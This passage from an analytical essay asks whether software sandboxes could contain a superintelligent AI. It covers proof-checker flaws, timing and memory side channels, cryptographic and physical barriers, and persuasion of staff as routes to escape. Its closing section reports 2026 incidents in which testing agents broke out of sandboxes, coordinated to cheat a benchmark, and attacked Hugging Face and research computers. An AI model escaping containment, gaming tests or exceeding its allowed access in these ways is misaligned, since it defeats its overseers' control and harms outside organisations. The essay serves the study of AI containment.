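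- Lean (2026) describes a privacy tool with over 12,000 lines of proof, which Amazon uses in its cloud service. The proof's trusted base leaves out Lean's compiler, because the developers wrote a separate tool to extract the finished program.

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) described "considerable disagreement" about whether verification was practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. AI has since made it much more plausible that it is. But each of these newer proofs covers one component, often for a single property, and the engineers' sandbox relies on a whole operating system.

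The length of a proof is probably no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, 65 times as many as the original seL4 proof, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). However, Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, whereas an operating system's specification is long and easy to get wrong. AI can search for a proof and have a machine check it, but there is no equivalent machine check that a specification captures everything the engineers care about. AI has therefore probably reduced the effort of getting specifications right by much less than the effort of proving.

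### Flaws in the checkers

If an untrusted AI writes the proofs, their reliability depends heavily on the checker. In the summer of 2026, several people found flaws in Lean's checker, usually with the help of AI.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it, and so did an older version of Nanoda, an independently written checker. But the disproof was false. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited two unrelated flaws, one in each checker. The Lean team released a fix within days. Nanoda's developers had fixed their flaw a week before anyone reported Lean's, so Nanoda's current version was safe.

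According to the Lean release notes, Lean's flaw could let a malicious program get the checker to accept any statement. That would include the statement that a sandbox is secure. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying, "This is going to keep happening." Brossard also points out that governments require formal methods for their highest grades of security certification, so a false proof could have consequences well beyond mathematics.

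A similar case had already occurred that month. According to the Lean notes for July 22, Patrick Hulin found a flaw while working with GPT-5.6 Sol, though it didn't affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. The notes for August 21 report that OpenAI's internal models discovered another flaw in the checker and that an OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for it. Nanoda caught both exploits, but a separate flaw that the Lean team fixed in the same release had fooled Nanoda too.

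In September, Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. It relied on an optional shortcut, outside the core of the checker, that adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. Anyone who used Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen the extra one.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such flaws in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which checked the proof of seL4. This is only a small reason to doubt seL4, because the proof's authors were trying to get it right, and an honest mistake is unlikely to match a flaw in the checker. The danger is much greater when a proof's author wants to deceive the checker. If the company's new model writes the proof that its own sandbox is secure, the checker becomes a software-only constraint on the model, and the original argument applies to it.

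A checker is still much easier to defend than a sandbox because it can be small, it does one job, and engineers can require a proof to pass several checkers. If three checkers each have a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the model can exploit, and these chances are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. The model would also have to exploit all three with the same proof. But checkers are often less independent than they seem. A third checker for Lean, lean4lean, shared the flaw behind the false Collatz disproof because its developers had adapted that part from Lean's own checker.

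### From the code to the assumptions

Once engineers have proved that their sandbox is secure, a model can escape only if an assumption behind the proof is false. Suppose the proof rests on ten assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false in a way the model could use. If these chances are independent, the model has a way out with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. That is the same as in the earlier sandbox with 100 flaws where the engineers had fixed 99.9% of them, but they can now concentrate on ten statements that they can write down and test.

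The model's greater ability could still matter, because the engineers can test only the assumptions they know they have made. A system that understood computers much better than they do might notice several they had missed, especially about the hardware, since almost every proof about software assumes that the hardware works as expected.

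## Why software isolation depends on hardware

A processor's manual defines the result of each instruction but guarantees little about how long the instruction takes or what traces it leaves inside the chip. A program can often measure those effects, so a sandbox could meet its specification exactly and still leak information. This is the strongest technical reason to doubt software-only constraints.

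### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The customer can stop it from reading any other files, but it may still pass the data on to the program's owner. Wrong results at least give the customer evidence of a problem, whereas a leak usually leaves none.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups, each of which has an equivalent in the engineers' sandbox:

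| Channel | Lampson's example | In the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The program creates a temporary file, and its owner checks whether the file exists | The model leaves a file where another program will read it |
| Legitimate | The program encodes data in the bill that its owner receives | The model hides a message in its answers |
| Covert | The program varies its workload, and another program notices the computer slowing down | The model's program does the same on the company's server |

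Writers now use "covert channel" more broadly, for any unintended route that carries information, and divide these routes into storage and timing channels. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) explains that a timing channel works only if both sides share a notion of time. It also distinguishes covert channels, where the sender cooperates with the receiver, from side channels, where a victim leaks information by running normally. The company's model could send data out through a covert channel or use a side channel to learn an engineer's password.

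Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program, but he considered this impractical. He thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so designers could in principle list them all and block each one. But he doubted anyone would find a rigorous way to complete the list for a system of even moderate complexity. As a less demanding alternative, he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting how much a channel can carry. Two years later, Lipner wrote that closing the covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Portland State University (2007).

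### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced an exact standard for isolation called noninterference. As SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, puts it, nothing one party does can influence what the other party later sees. Let *H* be the company's model and *L* another program on the same server. For every sequence of actions *w*,

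output<sub>*L*</sub>(*w*) = output<sub>*L*</sub>(*w* with all of *H*'s actions deleted)

Suppose *L* asks how much disk space is free. If the answer drops from 40 GB to 39 GB because the model wrote a large file, the equation fails. The engineers can fix this by giving each program its own share of the disk, so that *L* always gets "40 GB". But the answer might still take two milliseconds when the model is idle and five when it is busy, which would let the model send *L* about one bit per question. The sandbox then satisfies noninterference only if "output" means the text of the answer and excludes its time of arrival.

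The timing gap in seL4's proof is an example of this. Ge and colleagues explain that the proof does rule out storage channels in any part of the machine that the kernel touches.

Noninterference is also too strict a standard for the engineers, because they run the test to learn from the model's answers. It suits programs and people who should receive nothing from the model.

### Reading memory within one process

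In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) describe a processor as a simulator. It imitates a simple machine that carries out one instruction after another, using hidden parts such as caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. Many hidden states correspond to the same visible state. A program can't see the hidden states directly, but it can tell some of them apart by timing its next step, which may run faster in one than in another. Chip designers add these hidden parts to make some cases faster, so Mcilroy and colleagues consider the resulting timing channels fundamental rather than bugs.

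Speculative execution makes the problem much worse. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that fast processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and people had assumed that these errors didn't matter for security. But the discarded work can leave traces in hidden parts of the processor. For example, the processor may start reading a secret before a permission check has refused the request. The program never receives the secret directly, but it may be able to infer the value from timing.

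Mcilroy and colleagues worked at Google on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. They concluded that on most processors of the time, an untrusted program in almost any language with a clock could read all the memory of its own process. (A process is a running program with its own area of memory.) They then tried to restore secrecy with software alone:

| Defence in V8 | Effect on a JavaScript speed test | What it leaves open |
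|---|---|---|
| Stop speculation at every branch in the code | 2.8 times slower | Reads of out-of-date memory |
| Replace indirect jumps with a safer sequence | 1.52 times slower | Doesn't work on every make of processor |
| Force list positions back into range | 10% slower | Checks on anything other than lists |
| Blank out addresses after a wrongly guessed check | 19% slower | Other kinds of wrong guess |

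V8's engineers could prove that the last of these defences works when a processor wrongly guesses the result of a check, but only within their own model of a processor. Making clocks less precise didn't solve the problem, because a program can enlarge a small timing difference until even a coarse clock can measure it. Nothing they tried was effective when the processor read memory before an earlier write had taken effect. They also had to protect the defences from their colleagues' changes to V8, such as an optimisation that unintentionally removed some of them.

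Chrome's developers gave up on software defences as their main protection and put code from different websites into separate processes, which the hardware keeps apart.

This result is very good evidence for the existence condition, although it concerns the processors and defences of 2019 and so doesn't prove that software could never protect secrets within a process. Almost every fast processor had the weakness, and programmers couldn't have found it by checking their own code for mistakes. Mcilroy and colleagues note that "top minds" had overlooked it for decades, which shows that designers can miss a whole class of bypass for a very long time. But people did discover it, and other specialists could follow the explanation, so it doesn't show that some bypasses are beyond human understanding.

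### Separate processes and virtual machines

Some companies still isolate programs within one process because it is fast, as Cloudflare does for code that customers run on its servers. In 2026 researchers showed that Cloudflare's protection was insufficient, according to the security news site The Hacker News. Cloudflare improved its software and began using a processor feature that restricts access to parts of memory. The researchers accessed no customer data, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

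Moving the model into its own process or virtual machine is safer, but researchers keep finding gaps in that separation too. Many concern the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses where a program will go next:

- ETH Zurich's VMScape research found that manufacturers had only partly separated the predictor's records for cloud virtual machines from those for the host computer, as Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* reports.
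- VUSec's *Training Solo* describes attacks that would work even if that separation were perfect. Intel responded with updates to its processors' microcode, the internal instructions that a manufacturer can change after selling a chip.
- Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports another attack from the VUSec group in September. It targets software that translates programs while they run, including in browsers and the operating system's kernel.
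- In November, Google Cloud told customers about three more side-channel flaws in a line of AMD processors. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) says that customers needed to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines.

More than eight years after the Spectre attacks became public, researchers are still finding weaknesses of this kind, with no sign of an end, though that may only be because more people are looking. Each attack needs particular conditions, and patches can remove some of them. But engineers who relied on hardware separation in August had reason to revise their assumptions in September and again in November.

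### Time protection

Operating systems provide memory protection, which stops one program from reading or changing another's memory. Ge and colleagues argue that operating systems should also provide "time protection", so that one program can't affect the timing of another. Programs that share a chip affect each other's timing by competing for its hidden parts. The operating system can prevent this by dividing a part among the programs, or by clearing it whenever it switches between them.

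Whether it can divide a cache depends on the cache's design. Suppose the cache has size *S*, each piece of data has *w* places where it could go, and the operating system hands out memory in pages of size *P*. The number of separate portions is then

*S* / (*w* × *P*)

An 8 MB cache with 16 places and 4 KB pages has 128 portions, so the operating system could reserve half for the model's programs and half for everything else. A 32 KB cache with eight places has only one portion, so the operating system can't divide the cache and has to clear it instead. Clearing takes longer if a program has changed a lot of data, so a program can use the delay to send a message. Ge and colleagues address this by making every clearing last as long as the slowest possible one.

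Ge and colleagues built this into seL4 and report that it removed timing channels with little overhead, "within limitations of present hardware". One limitation is the shared connection between processor and memory. If two programs run at the same time, one can measure how heavily the other is using that connection, and the team thought a full solution was probably impossible on the hardware they had. Their strictest design therefore lets only one security domain (a group of programs under the same restrictions) run at a time.

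An operating system can divide or clear only the parts of a chip that the design lets it control, and chipmakers keep much of that design secret. Ge, Yarom and Heiser therefore called for "a new hardware-software contract" in the title of a paper that *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) cites. The existing contract is essentially the chip's manual, which covers the results of instructions. A new one would also have to cover the hidden parts of the chip that affect timing.

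*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) works out in more detail what such a contract must contain and gives a method for extending a kernel's existing security proof to cover time protection. The extended proof holds only if the kernel meets certain requirements and the hardware meets its part of the contract. If both did, a superintelligent model's skill at measuring tiny delays would be useless on the channels the proof covers, because there would be no timing differences to measure.

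### Errors in memory chips

Disturbance errors in memory chips change data, whereas side channels reveal it. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in closely packed rows of cells. Unusually heavy use of one row can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and flip a bit there, even though no program has written to it. *Spectre Attacks* mentions earlier work in which researchers altered physical memory using software alone. Thompson's evolved circuit probably relied on a similar influence between neighbouring parts of a chip.

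Suppose the sandbox stores a 0 to record that the model may not open a folder, and would store a 1 if it may. The engineers might have proved that no program in the sandbox can change that 0, but the proof assumes that memory keeps whatever the last program wrote. If the bit flipped to 1 anyway, the permission check would let the model open the folder, even though the check's code had no bug.

For this reason, disturbance errors threaten containment more directly than leaks do, but they are harder to use. Most flipped bits would do nothing noticeable, corrupt a file or crash a program, and only a few would open the folder. Defenders can use memory that detects and corrects errors, refresh the charges more often, or keep the model's data physically away from the system's own. These measures make a harmful error less likely but don't rule it out.

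### How much a slow channel can carry

Mcilroy and colleagues point out that speculative execution attacks can only read data. A model that reads a secret this way has not gained control of the server, though it might do so later if the secret is a password and the sandbox provides some way to use it.

A covert channel out of the sandbox also needs a receiver. Unless another program on the server is watching for the model's signal, a change in the computer's speed conveys no data. Even with a receiver, the channel's speed limits how much the model can send. The table shows how long different amounts of data take to send at one bit per second, and at about 80 and 8,000 bits per second, the rates at which Mcilroy and colleagues read memory within a process from JavaScript and C++ respectively.

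| Data | 1 bit per second | 80 bits per second | 8,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 4 minutes | 3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| A message of 140 characters | 19 minutes | 14 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| A 1 MB file | 93 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| A 1 GB file | 250 years | 3 years | 12 days |
| A 1 TB copy of a large model | 250,000 years | 3,200 years | 32 years |

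During a four-hour test, a channel of one bit per second could carry 1,800 characters, or about a page of text. That is enough for several passwords but far too little for a model to copy itself elsewhere. So a slow channel is a serious risk only if the server holds valuable secrets.

Noise slows a channel down without closing it. Lampson already noted that a suitable code can get a message through however small the program's effect on the system is, as long as it isn't zero. If each bit has a probability *p* of arriving wrong, the number of reliable bits per bit sent is at most

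1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

When 40% of bits arrive wrong, each bit sent carries at most about 0.029 bits of information. The 140-character message would then take at least 11 hours to send instead of 19 minutes, so engineers who add this much noise and end the test after four hours would keep the full message from getting through.

Designers can also remove other conditions an attack needs by keeping passwords off the server, installing the latest patches and running nothing else on the machine during the test. Reserving a whole machine for the model removes most of the sharing that side channels depend on, but the constraint then relies on hardware as well as software.

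### AI systems and hardware weaknesses

AI agents have used hardware channels that people already knew about. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that OpenAI's agents, when asked to, passed information between separate virtual machines through their shared hardware.

There is much less public evidence that AI systems can find new weaknesses in processors. Automated searches for side channels aren't new. *ProcReverser* (2026), which uses several AI agents to work out a processor's hidden design from its behaviour, cites earlier tools such as Osiris and ABSynthe. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (May 2026) said that nobody had systematically studied the use of language models to discover side channels. A TechRadar opinion article from August, *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*,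 argues that hardware weaknesses still require specialist expertise.

The closest recent discovery was in firmware, the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how the company's researchers and an internal model found a flaw in EDK II, the project on which most server firmware depends. The flaw was in software, not hardware, but in a layer that engineers would normally trust without reading.

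A superintelligent system might do much better at attacking the hardware itself. It wouldn't need the manufacturer's secret documents if it could run millions of small experiments on the chip and infer the design from how long each one took. The engineers could run the same experiments first, but they might not be able to fix the weaknesses they found in time. Anthropic expects the firmware patch to take months to reach machines in use, and a weakness in a chip's circuits may last until someone replaces the chip.

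## Cryptography, physical limits and constraints outside software

If the engineers can't fully trust their software or the chips it runs on, they can look for barriers that don't weaken as the model gets smarter, such as a random six-digit code with a limit of three tries. A superintelligence would have the same three-in-a-million chance of guessing the code as a person, because a random number has no pattern to work out. The launch code of eight zeros gave no such protection because it wasn't random.

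An information-theoretic barrier keeps the model from getting the information it needs. A computational barrier leaves the model with enough information to work out a secret, but doing so would take too long. A physical barrier deprives the model of a connection, energy or reach, as when a server has no network cable.

### The one-time pad

If the engineers encrypted the forbidden folder and kept the key on paper in a safe, a model that got past the permission check would find only scrambled text.

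With a one-time pad, the engineers add a random key letter to each letter of the message, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. Say the folder contains one four-letter word, and the model sees XKQB. It can work out that

OPEN + JVMO = XKQB

SHUT + FDWI = XKQB

Both sums are correct. In fact, each of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings has exactly one key that turns it into XKQB, and all the keys are equally likely. For any message *m* and scrambled text *c* of the same length,

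P(*m* given *c*) = P(*m*)

So the text gives the model no new information about the word except its length. A faster computer would only list all the candidates sooner.

This holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. If two messages share a key, subtracting one scrambled text from the other cancels the key, which often leaves enough to recover both messages. The key for a 1 TB file takes up another 1 TB, and somebody has to deliver it. The pad also protects only the message's secrecy. A model that already knew the word was OPEN could add ESQG to the scrambled text without knowing the key, and the engineers would later read SHUT.

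Encryption is no help with files that the model needs for its test, since those have to be readable on the server.

### Ciphers that rest on an assumption

Because pads are awkward, almost all encryption uses a short key many times. The scrambled text then usually fits only one readable message, and a model with unlimited time could find it by trying every key. Physics rules this out for long keys. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. If an ordinary computer erased just one bit for each possible 256-bit key, it would use over a trillion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime.

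But that rules out only the slow method. Nobody has proved that these ciphers have no shortcut, and cryptographers trust them because many people have looked for one and failed. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a joint statement with OpenAI, "Systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Until recently, people made nearly all of those attempts, so a cipher's survival is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker far above human level.

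In 2026, AI systems began making attempts of their own:

| Month | Target | Result | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | Breaking its smallest version became about 67 million times easier | None, since HAWK was only a candidate |
| July | AES with some of its steps removed | A new method of attack | None |
| October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted | None directly |
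| November | Structured lattices | A quantum attack that scales much better | None at the sizes in use |
| December | Undisclosed ciphers | Weaknesses in the mathematics | Not public |

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for computers to check who approved a file. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to develop and verify an attack on it, which cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> steps. At a billion steps per second, the time falls from 585 years to less than five minutes. The estimates for the two larger versions fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> and from 2<sup>288</sup> to 2<sup>182</sup>, which are still too many steps to be practical. HAWK had been public since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

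The same model's attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, works only against a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) calls both results substantial advances but says neither currently affects production systems.

RSA, an older and widely used cipher, relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. Its keys have had to get longer as computers and known factoring methods improved. The US standards agency stopped allowing 1,024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, and researchers factored an 829-bit number in 2020. The 2,048-bit keys now in common use are far harder to break.

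The October result shows that an assumption can fail without any cipher failing. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that, in the worst case, the time needed to find true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions grows exponentially with the number of values. OpenAI's model refuted it by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Yet Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could hold. The result also does not make P equal to NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. If P equalled NP, every problem whose answers are quick to check would also be quick to solve, and much of cryptography would lose its basis.

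### The lattice results

Post-quantum ciphers are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if they were large enough. Many rely on the difficulty of finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Designers often use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make the keys smaller. An internal Claude model found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that structure.

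The attack takes "quasi-polynomial" time, roughly *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> for a lattice whose components have size *n*. As a simplified example, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>. For an exponential attack that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, the number would rise from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>. Larger keys would therefore add much less security than people had thought.

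The true formula has much larger numbers in the exponent. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and reach higher security by adding components, so the better scaling doesn't apply to them directly.

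Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cipher, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. The panel expects the attack to improve, but whether that will ever reduce the computation needed to break the real standards is still an open question.

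Some lattice ciphers have a mathematical proof of security, but the proof depends on assumptions, as it does for a verified sandbox. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticised a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a lattice problem. The paper's proof assumes that certain problems on "ideal" lattices are hard in the worst case, and the blog argues that no expert today would recommend relying on that assumption.

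### The December warnings

On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers immediately. The next day, a British official confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

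Anthropic and OpenAI then explained on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but don't affect the post-quantum standards.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that, as of December 6, neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected standards or disclosed whether the discoveries break them or only weaken them. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who thinks 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA did tell operators to remove several widely used methods while accepting 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. But the NSA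 doesn't call those methods broken in its guidance, and it doesn't currently approve any of them for the operators' networks anyway, so Valsorda may be wrong.

If the weaknesses are serious, they will be among the best evidence so far for the existence and discovery conditions. The bypass would have been there even if a programmer had implemented the cipher perfectly. The weaknesses are weaker evidence for the advantage condition because, as far as anyone has disclosed, the defenders' own AI systems found them first.

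Fixing them will take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. A new cipher also can't protect data that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

To prepare for such failures, the expert panel recommends that engineers combine ciphers that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all, and design systems so that people can replace a broken cipher quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness. The panel also wants AI companies to disclose their failed attacks and the effort behind them. A cipher that had survived a long, documented attack by a very strong model would deserve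 more trust than one that only people had tested.

### A message defended against a stronger and stronger adversary

Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesised that computation, information theory and physics would still constrain a superintelligence, and they want security engineers to build on those limits. In their method, designers combine "primitives", basic building blocks grounded in mathematics or physics, into protocols. The designers then add practices that people can keep up, and state exactly what the attacker can do.

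In one example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, putting their equipment inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), adopting post-quantum ciphers and finally using a one-time pad made from true randomness.

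The cryptographic results of 2026 are a good reason to end with the one-time pad, because a mathematical discovery could weaken any of the other ciphers. New physics could still threaten the pad indirectly, for example by letting AIvan read the key through the wall of the safe.

Alice and Bob have an easier problem than the ten engineers. AIvan is outside and is only trying to read something, so Alice and Bob can refuse him everything. The engineers' model is already on their server, and they want it to run programs and give them answers, so they can't refuse it everything.

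*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that humans have already defeated the kinds of safeguards RAND proposes. The essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, which got into Iranian nuclear facilities despite an air gap, meaning they had no network connection. It adds that human manipulation can defeat Faraday cages and cryptography, and that limiting an AI's bandwidth may not help because the AI may need very little.

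These weaknesses are real, but most involve people. Stuxnet probably crossed the air gap on a USB drive that somebody plugged in, and an attacker who talks an employee into revealing a key hasn't broken the cipher. So the examples give little reason to think greater intelligence would let a system break the physical or mathematical barrier itself. The point about bandwidth is stronger, since even a one-bit-per-second channel can carry an encryption key in a few minutes.

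Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that "perfect containment may never exist". They aim to make each step take the attacker time, computation or energy, and to increase the chance that somebody notices. They are trying to prevent opportunity, one of the six conditions.

Delay is useful only if people can use the time to respond. An alarm during a four-hour test could save the engineers if one of them can cut the power, but an alarm after the model had copied itself to thousands of computers would help much less. In a separate RAND paper on countering a rogue AI, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably once the AI has spread around the world. Barriers meant to delay a model therefore have to take effect before it gets out of the facility.

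### Persuasion

An AI could get past a security measure without breaking it by persuading someone to let it through. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people a "side channel" for this reason, but they hypothesise that an AI couldn't rely on persuasion, because the person might refuse and raise the alarm. They suggest requiring several people's approval for important actions and splitting secrets between people.

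A one-time pad can split a secret between two people. If one employee keeps XKQB and another keeps JVMO, neither knows anything about the word OPEN, but together they can recover it. A model that persuaded one employee to reveal their letters would still learn nothing about the word.

How much a second approver helps depends on the rules for approval and reporting. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of persuading any given employee, independently of the others. If two named people must approve a file, it succeeds 4% of the time. If any two of ten employees can approve it and the model can try all ten, it succeeds 62% of the time. But if half of those who refuse also report the attempt, and the first report ends the test, its chance of success falls to at most about 11%. None of these rules would help much against a model that persuaded people 90% of the time, since two named approvers would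 both give in 81% of the time.

Experiments have found that AI systems can be as persuasive as people, and sometimes more so, so it is hard to assume that people would reliably resist a more capable system. However, participants in experiments usually risk nothing by changing their minds, whereas the engineers would be breaking a rule they wrote themselves, knowing that the model may try to persuade them to break it.

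The engineers can also have an automatic grader run the model's programs and show the team only a score out of 100, so nobody sees any argument the model makes for opening the folder. The team learns less from the test this way, and the grader is another program that could have flaws.

### Limits that hardware enforces

People also make mistakes when they design locks, circuits and buildings, so a system that is better at finding flaws might still get round a constraint that has been moved out of software, though its search would go differently.

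Some hardware constraints would still hold if the model took over the whole server:

| Constraint | What the model could not do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A one-way optical link from the server to a separate logging machine | Change log entries it had already sent | Send false entries or none |
| A mechanical timer on the power supply | Run on that server for more than four hours | Anything it can finish in four hours |
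| No network hardware | Send data over the company's network | Hide a message in its answers or on a drive that someone carries out |

A software constraint often runs on the same server as the model, so the model can test it thousands of times an hour. But the model can't experiment on a timer whose only connection to the server is the power cable.

Removing the network hardware also leaves engineers with fewer routes to check. An operating system's network code is long and could contain many errors. Without the hardware, most of the remaining routes fit on one page: drives that people carry, radio or sound that another device could pick up, signals along the power supply, and the model's own answers. Engineers may still miss one, as with covert channels, but they can check a short list much more thoroughly.

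Programmers can often patch software within days, while a faulty chip may stay in use for years. But software is also easier for a model to alter, since a model that controls the server can rewrite the server's programs but can't solder in a missing part.

A missing cable can't carry a signal, whatever the software does or whatever input it receives. But engineers can misunderstand the physics of their own equipment. For example, heavy use of one row in a memory chip can flip a bit in the next, contrary to what the designers assumed. A superintelligence couldn't break the laws of physics, but it might understand what they allow better than the engineers do.

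Constraints like these make escape through the sandbox much harder, because a software flaw alone is no longer enough. They are practical for a four-hour test, but a company that sells a model to millions of customers can't keep it on a disconnected server, and the model could try to persuade any customer who reads its answers to help it escape.

### Secure AI chips

Secure chips are meant to enforce constraints in hardware on computers that stay connected. Aguirre wants some form of them, as do Tegmark and Omohundro. Such a chip might run only programs with an approved digital signature, or stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. The model would then have to defeat the chip as well as the software around it.

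The chip would still depend on other barriers. It checks signatures with a cipher whose security rests on an unproved assumption, and its firmware is software that can have ordinary flaws. If the manufacturer builds the cipher permanently into the circuits and somebody breaks it, every chip may need replacing. The NSA similarly warned in December that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could later require "costly hardware replacement". The manufacturer could avoid replacing the chips by letting them accept updates, but then the model could attack the update mechanism.

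## What the 2026 isolation failures show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had relied mainly on software and its settings to isolate the tests, so these cases are the closest thing so far to a real trial of the argument. OpenAI's models got out through flaws the designers had missed, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake.

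### Flaws the designers had missed

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could build exploits. The models worked in sandboxes meant to keep their practice attacks away from real systems. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach one internal service that supplied ordinary software for their work.

Models found flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet, first during training in May and again during the ExploitGym tests in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July escape combined several previously unknown flaws. Once online, the agents searched for the benchmark's answers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later took full control of a group of OpenAI's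 research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI had tested this sandbox before using it, so its designers had looked for bypasses, but the models still found some first. That meets the discovery and advantage conditions, but it doesn't show that the designers couldn't have found the flaws. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had found other flaws in the same service during the company's review. A similar search before the tests might have found the flaws the agents used.

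The agents made some of their progress without discovering new flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents used passwords people had left exposed on the internet and, on July 19, gained further access through a publicly known flaw still present on one of the company's machines.

The agents also benefited from their numbers. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent could start from what another had found. The designers had assumed that each agent would work alone, so their threat model did not cover hundreds of agents searching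 together.

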